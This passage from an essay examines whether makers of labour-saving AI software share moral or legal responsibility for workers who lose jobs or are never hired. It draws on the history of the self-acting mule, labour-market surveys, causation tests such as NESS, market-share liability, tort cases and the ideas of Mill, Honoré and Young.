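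Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, told much the same story in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). He wrote that the owners wanted to free the trade from "galling slavery and impending ruin", by which he meant the spinners' union. He concluded from the machine's success that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Ure detested unions, so he is a poor witness to how the spinners behaved, but he is a better witness to the owners' aims, which he approved of and had no reason to disguise.

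Ure was equally frank about jobs. In an extract on Core2Learn's website, he says that the new mule led mills to discharge most of the men and keep the adolescents and children. One mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by doing without nearly forty spinners, who earned about 25 shillings each.

Premise 2 is false of Roberts, at least at the start. The buyers came to him with their reason for wanting the machine, and they had to persuade him to build it. Even so, he seems closer to those forty spinners than the maker of a spreadsheet is to a dismissed bookkeeper, because the buyers had told him exactly whom the machine was meant to replace and he agreed to build it for them.

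This suggests that premise 4 requires the wrong combination. A maker can be close to a loss even if it supplies only the means, provided that it builds them for a particular buyer's purpose. Roberts did this again in 1848, when the contractors for a railway bridge at Conway, in Wales, were having trouble with organised workmen and asked him for help. He designed a machine that punched holes in iron plates. By then he almost certainly knew why such customers came to him.

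Smiles says the difficulty of the mule tempted Roberts. If so, Roberts foresaw the spinners' loss without wanting it, and under the Catholic doctrine of cooperation he would be less to blame than the owners, assuming they did wrong. But Smiles admired inventors and wrote long after the strike, so his account of Roberts's motives may be too kind. The machine was also slow to repay its makers. According to Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts*, the 1825 version was unsuccessful and an improved one followed in 1830. The firm spent £12,000 on the invention and had recovered only £7,000 by 1839.

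Ure claims that news of the machine spread dismay through the union and weakened it before mills had widely adopted the invention. A modern employer could similarly point to a billboard for an AI employee when staff ask for a raise. The advertisement, rather than the software, would then be the means of harm, because the staff would lose money even though nobody had bought the product or lost a job.

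### Foresight and growing teams

Premise 1 is true of so many products that it adds little to the argument. Ure thought that every improvement in machinery aimed "to supersede human labour altogether, or to diminish its cost", according to extracts published by Fordham University. He exaggerated, since some machines do things that no amount of labour could. But if the makers of most machines can foresee that somebody will need fewer workers, foresight doesn't make any one of them especially close to the loss. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that premise 1 only rules out makers who are honestly surprised, and that the advertising is what brings a maker closer to the displaced worker.

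Carmichael-Jack would reject premise 1 for his own company, because he says his customers' sales teams grow. He mentions one customer that uses Ava alongside more than 1,000 human salespeople. This example shows that a company can use Ava and still have a large sales staff, but not whether the staff would have been larger without Ava.

His claim is more plausible for sales than for customer support. If each salesperson brings in more business, a firm may want more salespeople. But a support desk handles only the complaints it receives, so if its staff can suddenly handle five times as many, the firm has little use for the extra capacity. A support-software maker who promises that teams will grow should have to explain where the additional complaints will come from.

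### Whether the pitch supplies a reason

Buyers want lower costs before any salesman calls, as the mill owners certainly did, and this is a serious difficulty for premise 2. Telling a finance director that wages are expensive therefore contributes little to the decision to cut them.

Yet wanting to spend less is different from planning to dismiss 40 particular people, since a firm could also save money by renegotiating its rent or cancelling a conference. When a salesperson says that 60 support staff can do the work of 100, the pitch draws the firm's attention to the support desk, supplies a target and makes the cut look safe. Evidence is needed to establish whether the pitch gave a particular firm a reason for the cut. It probably did if the figure of 60 appeared in the maker's slides before it appeared in the buyer's budget, but it did not if the headcount plan is older than the first sales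 call.

Another objection is that nobody takes advertising literally, and a manager who reads "Stop hiring humans" on a bus shelter won't freeze recruitment because of it. This is a good defence of the billboard but not of the 96 per cent figure, which is a specific claim that a buyer could put into a spreadsheet. A maker that meant the boast only as a joke can be said to have intended less, but the effect on a manager who took it seriously is the same.

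"Labour-saving" may mean relief from drudgery rather than a smaller staff. A washing machine, for example, saves labour for someone who is usually glad to be relieved of it. Carmichael-Jack (2025), in *Artisan raises $25M series A*, described the company's mission as replacing "repetitive work", and his later essay complains that business development representatives type nearly the same opening line hundreds of times a week.

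The owner of a washing machine keeps the time it saves, but an employer decides what happens to time saved at work. Suppose that five salespeople each spend 80 per cent of their time on tedious emails. Software that takes over the emails leaves each of them with 20 per cent of a job, or one full-time job among the five. The employer can give them all better work or keep only one of them. The maker can therefore accurately describe the software either as removing drudgery or as letting one person do the work of five.

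In a single book, Ure recommended the spinning mule as a way to discharge spinners and wrote that machinery could free workers from "brute toil". He also repeated the story of a mule-spinner who had read several books while his machine ran. That spinner may well have enjoyed the books, but he had kept his job. Advertising a machine as relief from drudgery is a real defence only if the maker has some reason to believe that buyers will use the saved time to benefit the workers.

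### Whether buyers act on it, and what follows if they do

Premise 3 is a factual claim that advertising alone cannot establish. The evidence about Artisan does not identify any customer that dismissed someone because of the campaign. A firm may also have got its reason from someone other than the maker. For example, a mill owner who read about the £50 a week in Ure's book and then ordered the new mules from Roberts's firm got the reason from Ure, a chemist, rather than from the firm. Consultants, journalists and competitors' press releases can also supply such reasons.

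Premise 4 has a different weakness. Suppose an estate agent persuades a couple to sell their large house and move to another city, and their cleaner loses a day's work each week. The agent gave the couple both the means to move and a reason to do it, and the cleaner's loss was easy to foresee, but few people would think the agent bears any responsibility for it.

A defender could reply that the cleaner's loss was a side effect. The agent was selling sunshine and a smaller garden, and would have been just as pleased if the cleaner had found another client the same day. A labour-saving pitch is different because the benefit it offers is the wage the worker loses. This suggests a narrower premise, that someone shares responsibility for a loss if they supply the means and the reason for an act whose promised benefit is that loss.

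The narrower premise gives the right result in the cleaner's case, but it also covers an energy company that urges households to switch supplier, since the households' savings come out of the old supplier's income. Like the shopkeeper who opens next door to a rival, the energy company has done nothing wrong. The premise may therefore be true of responsibility in a thin sense without giving a displaced worker any complaint against the maker. To show that the worker does have a complaint, a critic has to explain why a worker has a stronger claim to keep a job than a company has to keep a customer.

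### The candour problem

If advertising a product as labour-saving makes its maker more responsible for displacing workers, a maker could reduce its responsibility by leaving that claim out of its advertising. Of two companies selling the same software to the same customers, the one that advertised the labour savings would get the blame.

Artisan and Salesforce come close to being such a pair. An article reposted by the blogger paserbyp contrasts Artisan's rude billboards with the approach of established companies that have reputations to protect, and notes that Salesforce relentlessly promoted a similar product, Agentforce, at its conference in September 2024. Yet Salesforce cut about 4,000 of its own support jobs, and no comparable cut is on record for Artisan.

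A maker may intend its product to replace workers without advertising it that way. If two makers both design their software to replace support staff and set the price by looking at salaries, they have the same aim, even if only one advertises it. The other maker is no more innocent just because its motives are harder to prove. Critics who want to know what a maker intends could look at its price list, its sales training and the savings calculator it shows to finance directors.

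In other cases, a maker who keeps quiet about saving labour does contribute to fewer dismissals. If the invented numbers were right, there would be 6 rounds of dismissals among 100 firms told that the tool was helpful, and 18 among 100 told that it saved labour. A maker who leaves out the labour-saving pitch to avoid the 12 extra rounds deserves credit. Giving that credit doesn't penalise candour, just as we don't penalise candour when we think worse of a pharmacist who volunteers which pills would kill an uncle whose money the customer would inherit.

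The objection is strongest when an advertisement changes only what the public knows. Suppose every buyer has already worked out the saving, so dismissals are equally common with or without the advertisement. Workers who see it at least learn what is coming and can look for other jobs or organise. Blaming the maker for the advertisement would then encourage other makers to move the message from billboards to private meetings, where buyers would still hear it and workers would not. Artisan's change of slogan to "Be More Human" is a useful test. If Ava, its price and its customers' staffing decisions were the same in September 2026 as in July, it is hard to see how the new slogan alone could have made the company less responsible for those decisions.

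### Forecasts of job loss

AI executives also talk about lost jobs outside advertisements. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He said that the companies producing the technology had a duty to be honest about what was coming. Such a forecast could be read as a sales pitch or as a warning.

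A maker's statement that its product will replace workers can be both a warning and an advertisement, because people with different interests hear it, and the maker cannot choose which of them will act. A legislator may take it as a reason to prepare unemployment support, and a student as a reason to choose a different career. An investor may conclude that the company's products will be worth a great deal. A manager may worry that competitors are about to cut their costs, and start planning dismissals she would not otherwise have considered.

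A speaker's requests are some guide to what the speaker wants. In an essay, Carmichael-Jack predicts that the transition to AI will be "uneven and politically ugly" and calls for a generous universal income, which reads like a warning to governments. The essay ends by suggesting that the companies that first work out how to combine people with AI will do best, which reads like advice to buy. A forecast is more credible as a warning if the speaker supports measures that would disadvantage the company, and less credible if the company uses the same figures in its sales presentations.

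An AI executive who sincerely warns that AI will displace workers is still responsible for what the company does. A reservoir owner who tells the village below that the dam may burst has behaved better than one who says nothing, but the warning doesn't entitle him to keep raising the water level. The executive might answer that other companies would develop the technology anyway. A manager frightened by the forecast might indeed buy from one of them, since a prediction about AI in general, unlike a billboard with a phone number, doesn't direct her to a particular seller.

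## Whether a lost job can be traced to one maker

How close a maker is to a lost job matters only if its product was a cause in fact of the loss. A dismissed worker who blames the maker has to establish three things:

1. AI reduces employment, at least in some occupations.
2. AI led this employer to cut this job.
3. The AI in question was this maker's product.

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts similarly distinguish between whether a substance can cause a disease (general causation) and whether it caused this patient's disease (specific causation). Asbestos and smoking both cause lung cancer, so a smoker who once worked with asbestos can prove general causation and still lose. Likewise, a worker could show that AI destroys support jobs across the economy without showing that it destroyed hers.

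### Employment in general

In November 2026 researchers from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, which helps states and employers prepare workers for an AI economy, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, against the 33.4 million that the trend would predict. The researchers say that firms never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

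This method cannot show what caused the gap, because the gap includes the effects of everything that changed after 2019. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of it. Their figures on entry-level jobs are more suggestive of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. This makes a cause common to all industries less likely, but it does not count against a cause that hit the AI-using industries hardest, such as a slump in technology.

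Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI's Foundation helped to launch RAISE US. It isn't obvious which way this connection to AI makers would bias an estimate, since an AI company may want its technology to look powerful but not harmful.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that AI had no detectable effect on employment. They used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI, then compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to see whether the exposed ones diverged from the rest after 2023. Real wage growth in the exposed occupations declined by 6.7 per cent, and the lowest earners fared worst. If this is right, some people AI has harmed still have their jobs and are paid less. But a study of whole occupations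 could miss a fall in junior hiring if firms kept their experienced staff.

Semafor reports two findings that seem to conflict. A Stanford analysis found that early-career jobs in fields exposed to AI had declined by 4.8 per cent in a year, while a study by the financial technology company Ramp found that firms using AI grew their workforces by 10.2 per cent in the two years after adopting it. Both could be true, since firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, or firms that buy it may take customers from firms that don't. In the second case, a worker could lose her job because of a maker's product that her employer never bought.

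The cause of unemployment among young graduates is also disputed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that their unemployment rate reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026 and says AI may be partly responsible. McKinsey cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise to remote work, which makes it harder to train novices.

The evidence that junior hiring has fallen in some occupations is reasonably good, but the evidence for a large fall in total employment is much weaker. Much of this evidence covers 2025 or early 2026, when AI systems were less capable than they are now.

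### Whether AI led this firm to cut this job

Executives are better placed than economists to know why their own firms cut jobs. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that more than 90 per cent of executives had seen no effect of AI on employment at their firms. The figure comes from *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years", with five possible answers ranging from an increase of more than 5 per cent to a decrease of more than 5 per cent. The share answering "no impact" was 95 per cent in Germany, 89 per cent in the United States and Britain, and 81 per cent in Australia.

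The survey is unusually careful. Central banks run three of its four panels, and staff on the American panel check who the respondents are and do not pay them. But an average effect close to zero could reflect cuts at some firms and extra hiring at others. The question also leaves out jobs lost at firms whose competitors adopted AI, and the survey does not cover most of 2026. The same executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the following three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

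A December 2025 survey by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan seems to contradict these answers. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39 per cent of the 1,006 executives surveyed had made low to moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 21 per cent had made large ones. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they were actually using, according to Tom's Hardware. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) accordingly titled their article *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*. A firm that cut jobs in anticipation of AI could truthfully have told Yotzov and colleagues that adopting it had made no difference, so the two surveys may conflict less than they seem to.

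When a firm cuts jobs in anticipation of AI, the losses are hard to trace to any product. If a firm dismissed 40 people in March because its managers expected good support software by the end of the year, the software it bought in December did not cause the dismissals. Makers' statements about AI may have contributed, but it would be hard to single out one maker's statements.

Public announcements are weaker evidence than confidential surveys. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, 21 per cent of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These figures count employers' stated reasons, and employers have some incentive to blame AI because it makes them look efficient, whereas blaming falling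 sales makes them look weak.

In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* adds that only 9 per cent said AI had fully replaced certain roles, though 45 per cent said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. Some of the 59 per cent may have emphasised AI when it was one real reason among several.

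Jobs can also be lost "because of AI" in different ways. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 workers in February 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team could do more with the tools Block was building. Meta had cut 1,000 jobs from its metaverse division in January as it moved money into AI devices. The Irish Times (2026), which describes both cases, quotes the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey as saying he had seen no compelling evidence that such firms were automating much work. Meta moved money away from its metaverse workers instead of using AI to do their jobs, so a maker of labour-saving software would not be responsible for those cuts.

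Employers attribute fewer layoffs to AI when they have to report the cause to the state. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a large layoff to tick a box if automation contributed to it, and to name the technology. The National Law Review found that more than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year and none attributed a layoff to AI or automation. Perhaps AI caused none of these layoffs, or perhaps employers feared what regulators or unions would do with the answer. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff.

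A form that names the technology could help a worker establish why the firm cut her job and whose product was involved. The firm's own records would help more. Suppose the support desk received 1,000 requests a day before and after the purchase, and the software now settles 400 of them. If the headcount plan lists that as the reason for needing 40 fewer people, there is strong evidence that the software led to the cuts. If requests instead fell to 600 a day because a large client left, the firm could have managed with 60 people and no software.

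Even good records may lead to several makers. The company whose name is on the contract may have built its support agent on another company's language model and hired a consultancy to install it. All three companies could be causes in fact of the same dismissal. But the buyer may not know which model the agent used, and the seller may have changed models halfway through the year.

### "If we had not sold it, a rival would have"

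Suppose records clearly show that a buyer dismissed 40 people because of software it bought from Maker A. Maker A can still argue that Maker B was offering an equivalent product at the same price, and that the buyer would otherwise have bought that one and dismissed the same people.

If this is true, A's sale fails the but-for test, since the workers would have lost their jobs without it. B is not a cause either, because it sold nothing to this buyer. Had B made the sale, it could have given the same defence by pointing to A. Under this test, the more companies are ready to make a sale, the less any one of them causes by making it. No seller in a competitive market would therefore count as a cause, although all 40 people would still have their jobs if nobody had sold the software.

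The NESS test avoids this result. Under this test, a condition is a cause of the dismissals if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that actually occurred and were together sufficient for the dismissals. One such set contains A's sale, software that works, a steady number of requests and managers who want to save on wages. Without A's sale, the remaining conditions are not sufficient, and B's willingness to sell does not fill the gap because it is not in the set. A's sale is therefore a cause. A sufficient set containing B's willingness instead would also need B to have delivered software, which never happened, so B's willingness is not a cause.

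The answer changes if both companies sold software to the buyer. Suppose the buyer uses A's software for half of the 400 routine requests and B's for the other half, and either product could have handled them all. The job loss is then overdetermined. As with the two forest fires, neither sale passes the but-for test, but both are causes under NESS. NESS can also count a sale that was not sufficient on its own. If three makers each sold software that could handle 200 requests, any two products would have been enough, so each sale is a necessary part of a sufficient set made up of that sale and one other.

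A rival that would have made the sale may be no more scrupulous than the maker that did. Like Abrams's poisoner, whose victim died of a heart attack before eating, the rival was prepared to act but didn't cause the result. People's ordinary judgments seem to match NESS here, since participants in Cheung and colleagues' experiments rated an attacker highly as a cause even though they thought someone else might well have replaced him.

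NESS has its own difficulty when the product played no part in the decision. Suppose the buyer lost its largest client, decided to dismiss the same 40 people, and only then bought A's software. The software, the steady flow of remaining requests and the managers' wish to save money might seem to form a sufficient set, which would make A a cause of dismissals that were already settled. A defender of NESS can reply that the set is incomplete unless the managers acted on what the software could do. This seems right, but it means that applying the test still requires finding out why the firm cut the jobs.

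The objection about rivals is also a factual claim, and often less certain than it sounds. B might have charged more, sold a worse product or arrived a year later. If B would have arrived a year later, A's sale is a but-for cause of a year's lost wages, though not of the eventual dismissals.

A can express its confidence about B as a probability. In an earlier example, the sale raised each worker's risk of dismissal from 0.05 to 0.2, an increase of 0.15. If there was a 90 per cent chance that a rival would have made the same sale, A's decision to sell added only a tenth of that increase, or 0.015. For one support desk of 100 people, that is 1.5 expected dismissals. If A sells to 100 firms with desks of that size, the total is 150.

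This way of counting helps a maker decide whether to sell, since it estimates how many jobs a refusal would save. It does not identify who caused the dismissals that occurred. A maker could correctly conclude that refusing would save hardly any jobs and still be a cause, under NESS, of every dismissal its software led to.

### The worker who was never hired

All of this assumes that there is a dismissed worker who can ask why she lost her job. If the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US are right, most of the missing jobs were not lost through dismissals. Yotzov and colleagues found something similar when they asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their staff how the reduction would happen. Those firms expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people.

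Suppose AI reduces the number of openings in some field from 1,000 to 920, and 5,000 people apply. Employers then reject 4,080 applicants instead of 4,000. The additional 80 missed out on a job because of AI, but they are only about 2 per cent of those rejected. A civil court normally requires a claimant to show that her claim is more likely true than not, but there is a 98 per cent chance that any given one of the 4,080 would have been rejected anyway.

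Better records would help only a little. An employer that received applications before cancelling a vacancy might know whom it was about to choose. But if it never advertised the post, nobody applied. There may then be no fact about who would have got the job, and the other 920 employers can't supply the answer either.

The harm to the 5,000 as a group is still real. Their average chance of a job fell from 20 per cent to 18.4 per cent. An economist can measure this loss, and a government can respond to it, without knowing which 80 people would have been hired. A lawsuit by one applicant against one maker is poorly suited to remedying it, because she would have to prove both that she was one of the 80 and that this maker's product was the reason she wasn't hired.

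### Market-share liability

American courts have sometimes let a claimant win without identifying the maker of the product that injured her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken.

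The California Supreme Court let her proceed if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with 30 per cent of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. It might never have sold a pill to that family, but over many cases it would pay for roughly as much harm as its pills had caused.

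The table sets out the conditions that made this approach workable for DES, and whether they hold for support software.

| Condition | DES | Support software |
|---|---|---|
| The injured person is known | Yes | Yes after a dismissal, but usually not if the firm never hired anyone |
| This kind of product caused the injury | Sindell had to prove it, but could point to a disease linked to the drug | Often unclear, since firms cut jobs for many reasons |
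| The products were interchangeable | Yes, the makers used one formula | No, they differ in ability, price and marketing |
| The claimant cannot identify the maker | Yes, after many years | Rarely, since the buyer has a contract |
| The makers were at fault | Sindell alleged inadequate testing and warnings | Not if the software works and the maker described it honestly |

Market-share liability fits the hiring problem especially badly because it helps a known victim who cannot identify the maker. Sindell knew that she was ill but not which company had made the pills responsible. When a vacancy goes unfilled, the employer may know exactly whose software it uses, but nobody knows who would have been hired.

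Market share also does not help to separate the jobs lost because of AI from the rest. Suppose firms in an industry dismiss 1,000 people, and economists estimate that AI led to 300 of the dismissals but cannot tell which. Three makers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market could split the cost of those 300 jobs as 150, 90 and 60. But each of the 1,000 workers has only a 30 per cent chance of being among the 300. A court would have to reject every claim or award each worker 30 per cent of her loss, and *Sindell* did not authorise the second. Sales would also be a poor measure of each maker's contribution, because the market leader might sell mostly to firms that dismiss nobody.

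Differences in marketing are a further obstacle. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers accused of negligent marketing, partly because guns are not interchangeable and partly because each maker's marketing could have contributed to the illegal gun market in different ways and to different extents. Anyone who thinks a maker is more responsible for job losses if it advertised its product as saving labour faces the same problem, since market-share liability treats makers alike for every copy they sell.

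Market-share liability would fit a narrower case. Suppose five makers sell nearly identical support software and all falsely claim that 60 people can use it to do the work of 100. An employer believes the claim, dismisses 40 people and later goes bankrupt, leaving no record of which product it bought. The workers can be identified, they lost their jobs because of this kind of software, and all five makers were at fault. If a court also accepted that the makers owed a duty to the workers, and not only to the employer they misled, it could divide the loss among the makers by market share. If the employer's invoices showed which maker sold it the software, the workers could sue that maker instead.

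## Whether displacement is a wrong, and who owes the worker what

Suppose a dismissed support worker proves that she lost her job because of one maker's software. The maker can admit that it harmed her and still deny that it wronged her, because it caused the loss only by offering her employer a better bargain. Neither the law nor ordinary morality usually treats people who lose money to fair competition as victims of a wrong. If displacement is a loss of this kind, the maker has not wronged her, however directly its software caused the loss.

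### Losses from fair competition

The principle is old in English law. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), Samuel Keeble had a pond fitted with nets for catching wild ducks, and his neighbour Edmund Hickeringill fired guns from his own land to scare the ducks away. Chief Justice Holt decided for Keeble. According to one report of the case, which spells the neighbour's name "Hickeringall", Holt considered catching wildfowl a lawful employment and thought Keeble could sue like any tradesman harmed in his trade.

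Under Holt's reasoning, a trader can lose business without having a right to sue. A schoolmaster who opens a new school and attracts pupils from an old one does the old school no legal wrong. But, in the words of another report, *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, "he must not shoot guns at the scholars of the other school". The old school could lose the same number of pupils either way, so the difference lies in the method. A maker who sells employers a cheaper way to answer complaints resembles the new school. A maker who spread false stories about support staff stealing customers' card numbers would be more like the schoolmaster who shoots at the pupils.

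In *Mogul Steamship Co v McGregor, Gow & Co* (1892), a group of shipowners wanted to keep the tea trade from China to themselves. They offered a rebate to merchants who used only their ships, and when Mogul sent ships to Hankow, they cut their rates so far that Mogul had to carry tea at a loss. The House of Lords held that they owed Mogul nothing, since they had used no unlawful means and were pursuing their own profit. In the court below, Lord Justice Bowen had called a duty to trade without ever harming rivals "a strange and impossible counsel of perfection". By this standard, a maker could openly aim to replace support staff, and even sell at a loss to do it, without wronging those workers. But modern competition law forbids some of what the shipowners did, so legislatures can change what counts as fair.

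Courts also limit claims for carelessness. They usually refuse to compensate purely economic loss, meaning financial loss not caused by injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin & Co* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting steel. The factory recovered £368 for the spoiled metal in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have made on four more melts before the power returned. One reason for the rule is the fear of what Cardozo called in 1931 liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A displaced worker's lost wages are purely economic loss. A maker who carelessly exaggerated what its software could do might therefore owe nothing to the staff whom a buyer dismissed, even if it owed something to the buyer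 for relying on the claim.

The law does give workers limited protection when someone persuades their employer to dismiss them. Since *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a theatre manager lured away a singer under contract to a rival, someone who knowingly persuades another person to break a contract may have to pay for the loss. A labour-saving pitch may persuade employers to end contracts, but an employer who gives proper notice does not break the contract. A salesman who urged a buyer to dismiss 40 people without the notice they were due would risk liability.

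John Stuart Mill gave the moral version of the argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, but that society should still let people compete because everyone is better off in the long run if they do. In his view, the losers have no right to be spared this kind of suffering, and society should interfere only when the winner has used "fraud or treachery, and force".

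Mill thought that an inventor whose machine displaces workers does no wrong, but that the state still has a duty to those workers. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that improvements in machinery almost always put some group of labourers out of work, even when total employment does not fall. He thought legislators could have no more legitimate concern than people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity", and that if machinery ever spread fast enough to reduce the funds for employing labour, governments should slow it down.

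Economists make a similar point by distinguishing two kinds of external cost. A factory that pollutes a river harms the fishermen downstream by leaving fewer fish for anyone to catch. When a second bakery opens and bread gets cheaper, the first baker loses through lower prices, and customers gain what the baker loses. Economists call this second kind a pecuniary externality. In an idealised competitive market it wastes nothing, so there is no efficiency reason to discourage it. On this view, lost wages at the support desk are a pecuniary loss, and there is no more reason to tax the software than to tax the new bakery.

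That conclusion depends on the idealised market. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that losses passed through prices can make an economy less efficient when people lack information or cannot insure themselves. Support staff cannot buy insurance against their occupation becoming obsolete, so they bear a risk that could have been shared among many more people.

### What a displaced worker loses

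Losing a job is often much worse than losing a customer. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American earnings records to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They compared the men's earnings over the next 20 years with those of similar men who kept their jobs, and expressed the gap as a present value, which gives less weight to later years. The loss was equivalent to 1.4 years of former earnings for men laid off when unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8 per cent.

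Later studies agree that the losses last, but disagree about why. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) studied workers in Washington State and found that most moved to employers that generally paid as well as their old ones. These workers still earned less, mainly because they had lost jobs that suited them unusually well. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found that moving to lower-paying firms mattered more, and that losses nearly doubled in downturns.

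Some of the harm from displacement does not pass through prices. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. These extra deaths are a net loss to society, because nobody gains what the men lost.

The gains from the software could cover the workers' losses. Suppose that each of the 40 dismissed workers earned $40,000 a year and that the software costs $400,000 a year. The buyer saves $1.2 million a year ($1.6 million in wages, less the fee). If each worker loses 1.4 years of earnings, or $56,000, over two decades, the total is $2.24 million, which the buyer's savings would cover in about two years. With the higher figure of 2.8 years of earnings, it would take nearly four. Both figures probably overstate the loss at a typical support desk, where many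 people have been in the job for less than three years.

Many economists would count this as an improvement, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the workers are still worse off unless someone actually compensates them. The buyer may not keep the savings, either. If its competitors buy similar software, prices will fall and the savings will go to customers, who each gain a few dollars and have never heard of the 40 workers.

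This helps explain why a worker might have a stronger claim than a company that loses a customer. Most companies have many customers, and investors can own shares in many companies, but most workers have one job. The size of a loss is a reason for someone to help, but it takes a further argument to show that the maker must be the one to do so.

### Owing money for a justified act

One such argument starts from cases in which someone does nothing wrong and still has to pay. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at Vincent's dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, doing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because they had deliberately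 saved the ship at the dock's expense. If the storm had driven a drifting ship into the dock, the owner would have owed nothing.

Like the shipowner in *Vincent*, the buyer that replaces its support worker improves its own position by deliberately imposing a loss on someone else. But Vincent owned his dock, whereas the worker does not own her job, so *Vincent* gives her no claim unless the dismissal overrides some right she has.

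Legislatures can give displaced workers a right to compensation. In Britain, an employer may lawfully dismiss someone because it no longer needs the work done, but it usually owes a redundancy payment if that person has worked there for at least two years. The payment increases with age and length of service. Federal law in the United States requires no such payment, only 60 days' notice of large layoffs, and a layoff of 40 people at one site is normally too small to qualify. Both countries' laws impose these duties on the employer, not on the maker of the technology that replaced the worker.

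Honoré thought that people are responsible for the outcomes of what they do even without fault, which he called outcome responsibility. In a 1988 essay he compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their choices turn out well, so it is fair that they also answer for bad results, provided they have a reasonable chance of winning more often than they lose. He thought this responsibility included a duty to pay only when there was something more, such as an especially risky activity.

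In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) develops a similar view with the case of Ed, a builder who has contracted to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Despite his sensible management, strikes, accidents and bad weather make him late. He owes the college an explanation and perhaps a reduced price, because he ran the project, stood to profit from it and therefore owned its risks. His subcontractors own fewer of the risks because they control less. Adams quotes Honoré's principle that whoever will enjoy the advantages of an uncertain situation should bear the losses "that may equally flow from that situation", since otherwise the terms of the bet would be "heads I win, tails you lose".

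The principle gives a plausible reason for the maker to pay something. The maker profits from each sale and has some control over how buyers use the product, though much less than buyers have over staffing. The buyer would bear the larger share, by analogy with Ed and his subcontractors.

Two features of Adams's account, however, weaken the case against the maker. He thinks the duty to make amends usually extends an earlier responsibility to look after the same area of life, and that its moral force comes mostly from people counting on each other. Support staff count on their employer, but few count on a software company they may never have heard of. But Adams explains responsibility without fault mainly by saying that it can be right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. That explanation fits the maker, who sells to a hundred firms without knowing which will cut staff, better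 than it fits the buyer, who chooses the dismissals.

### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother whose landlord sells her building to a developer. Sandy needs a flat near a bus route to her job, finds none she can afford, spends her savings on a car, and then cannot pay the three months' rent that landlords want in advance. She and her children are about to become homeless. Everyone she has dealt with has acted lawfully, and some have been kind. Young still thinks Sandy has suffered an injustice, and attributes it to many people following accepted rules in the housing market rather than to the person closest to the harm.

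Under what Young calls the social connection model, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. This responsibility looks forward and carries no blame, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on four things:

- power to influence the process;
- privilege, or how much the person benefits from it;
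- interest in changing it, which the victims themselves usually have;
- collective ability, such as belonging to an organisation that can already act.

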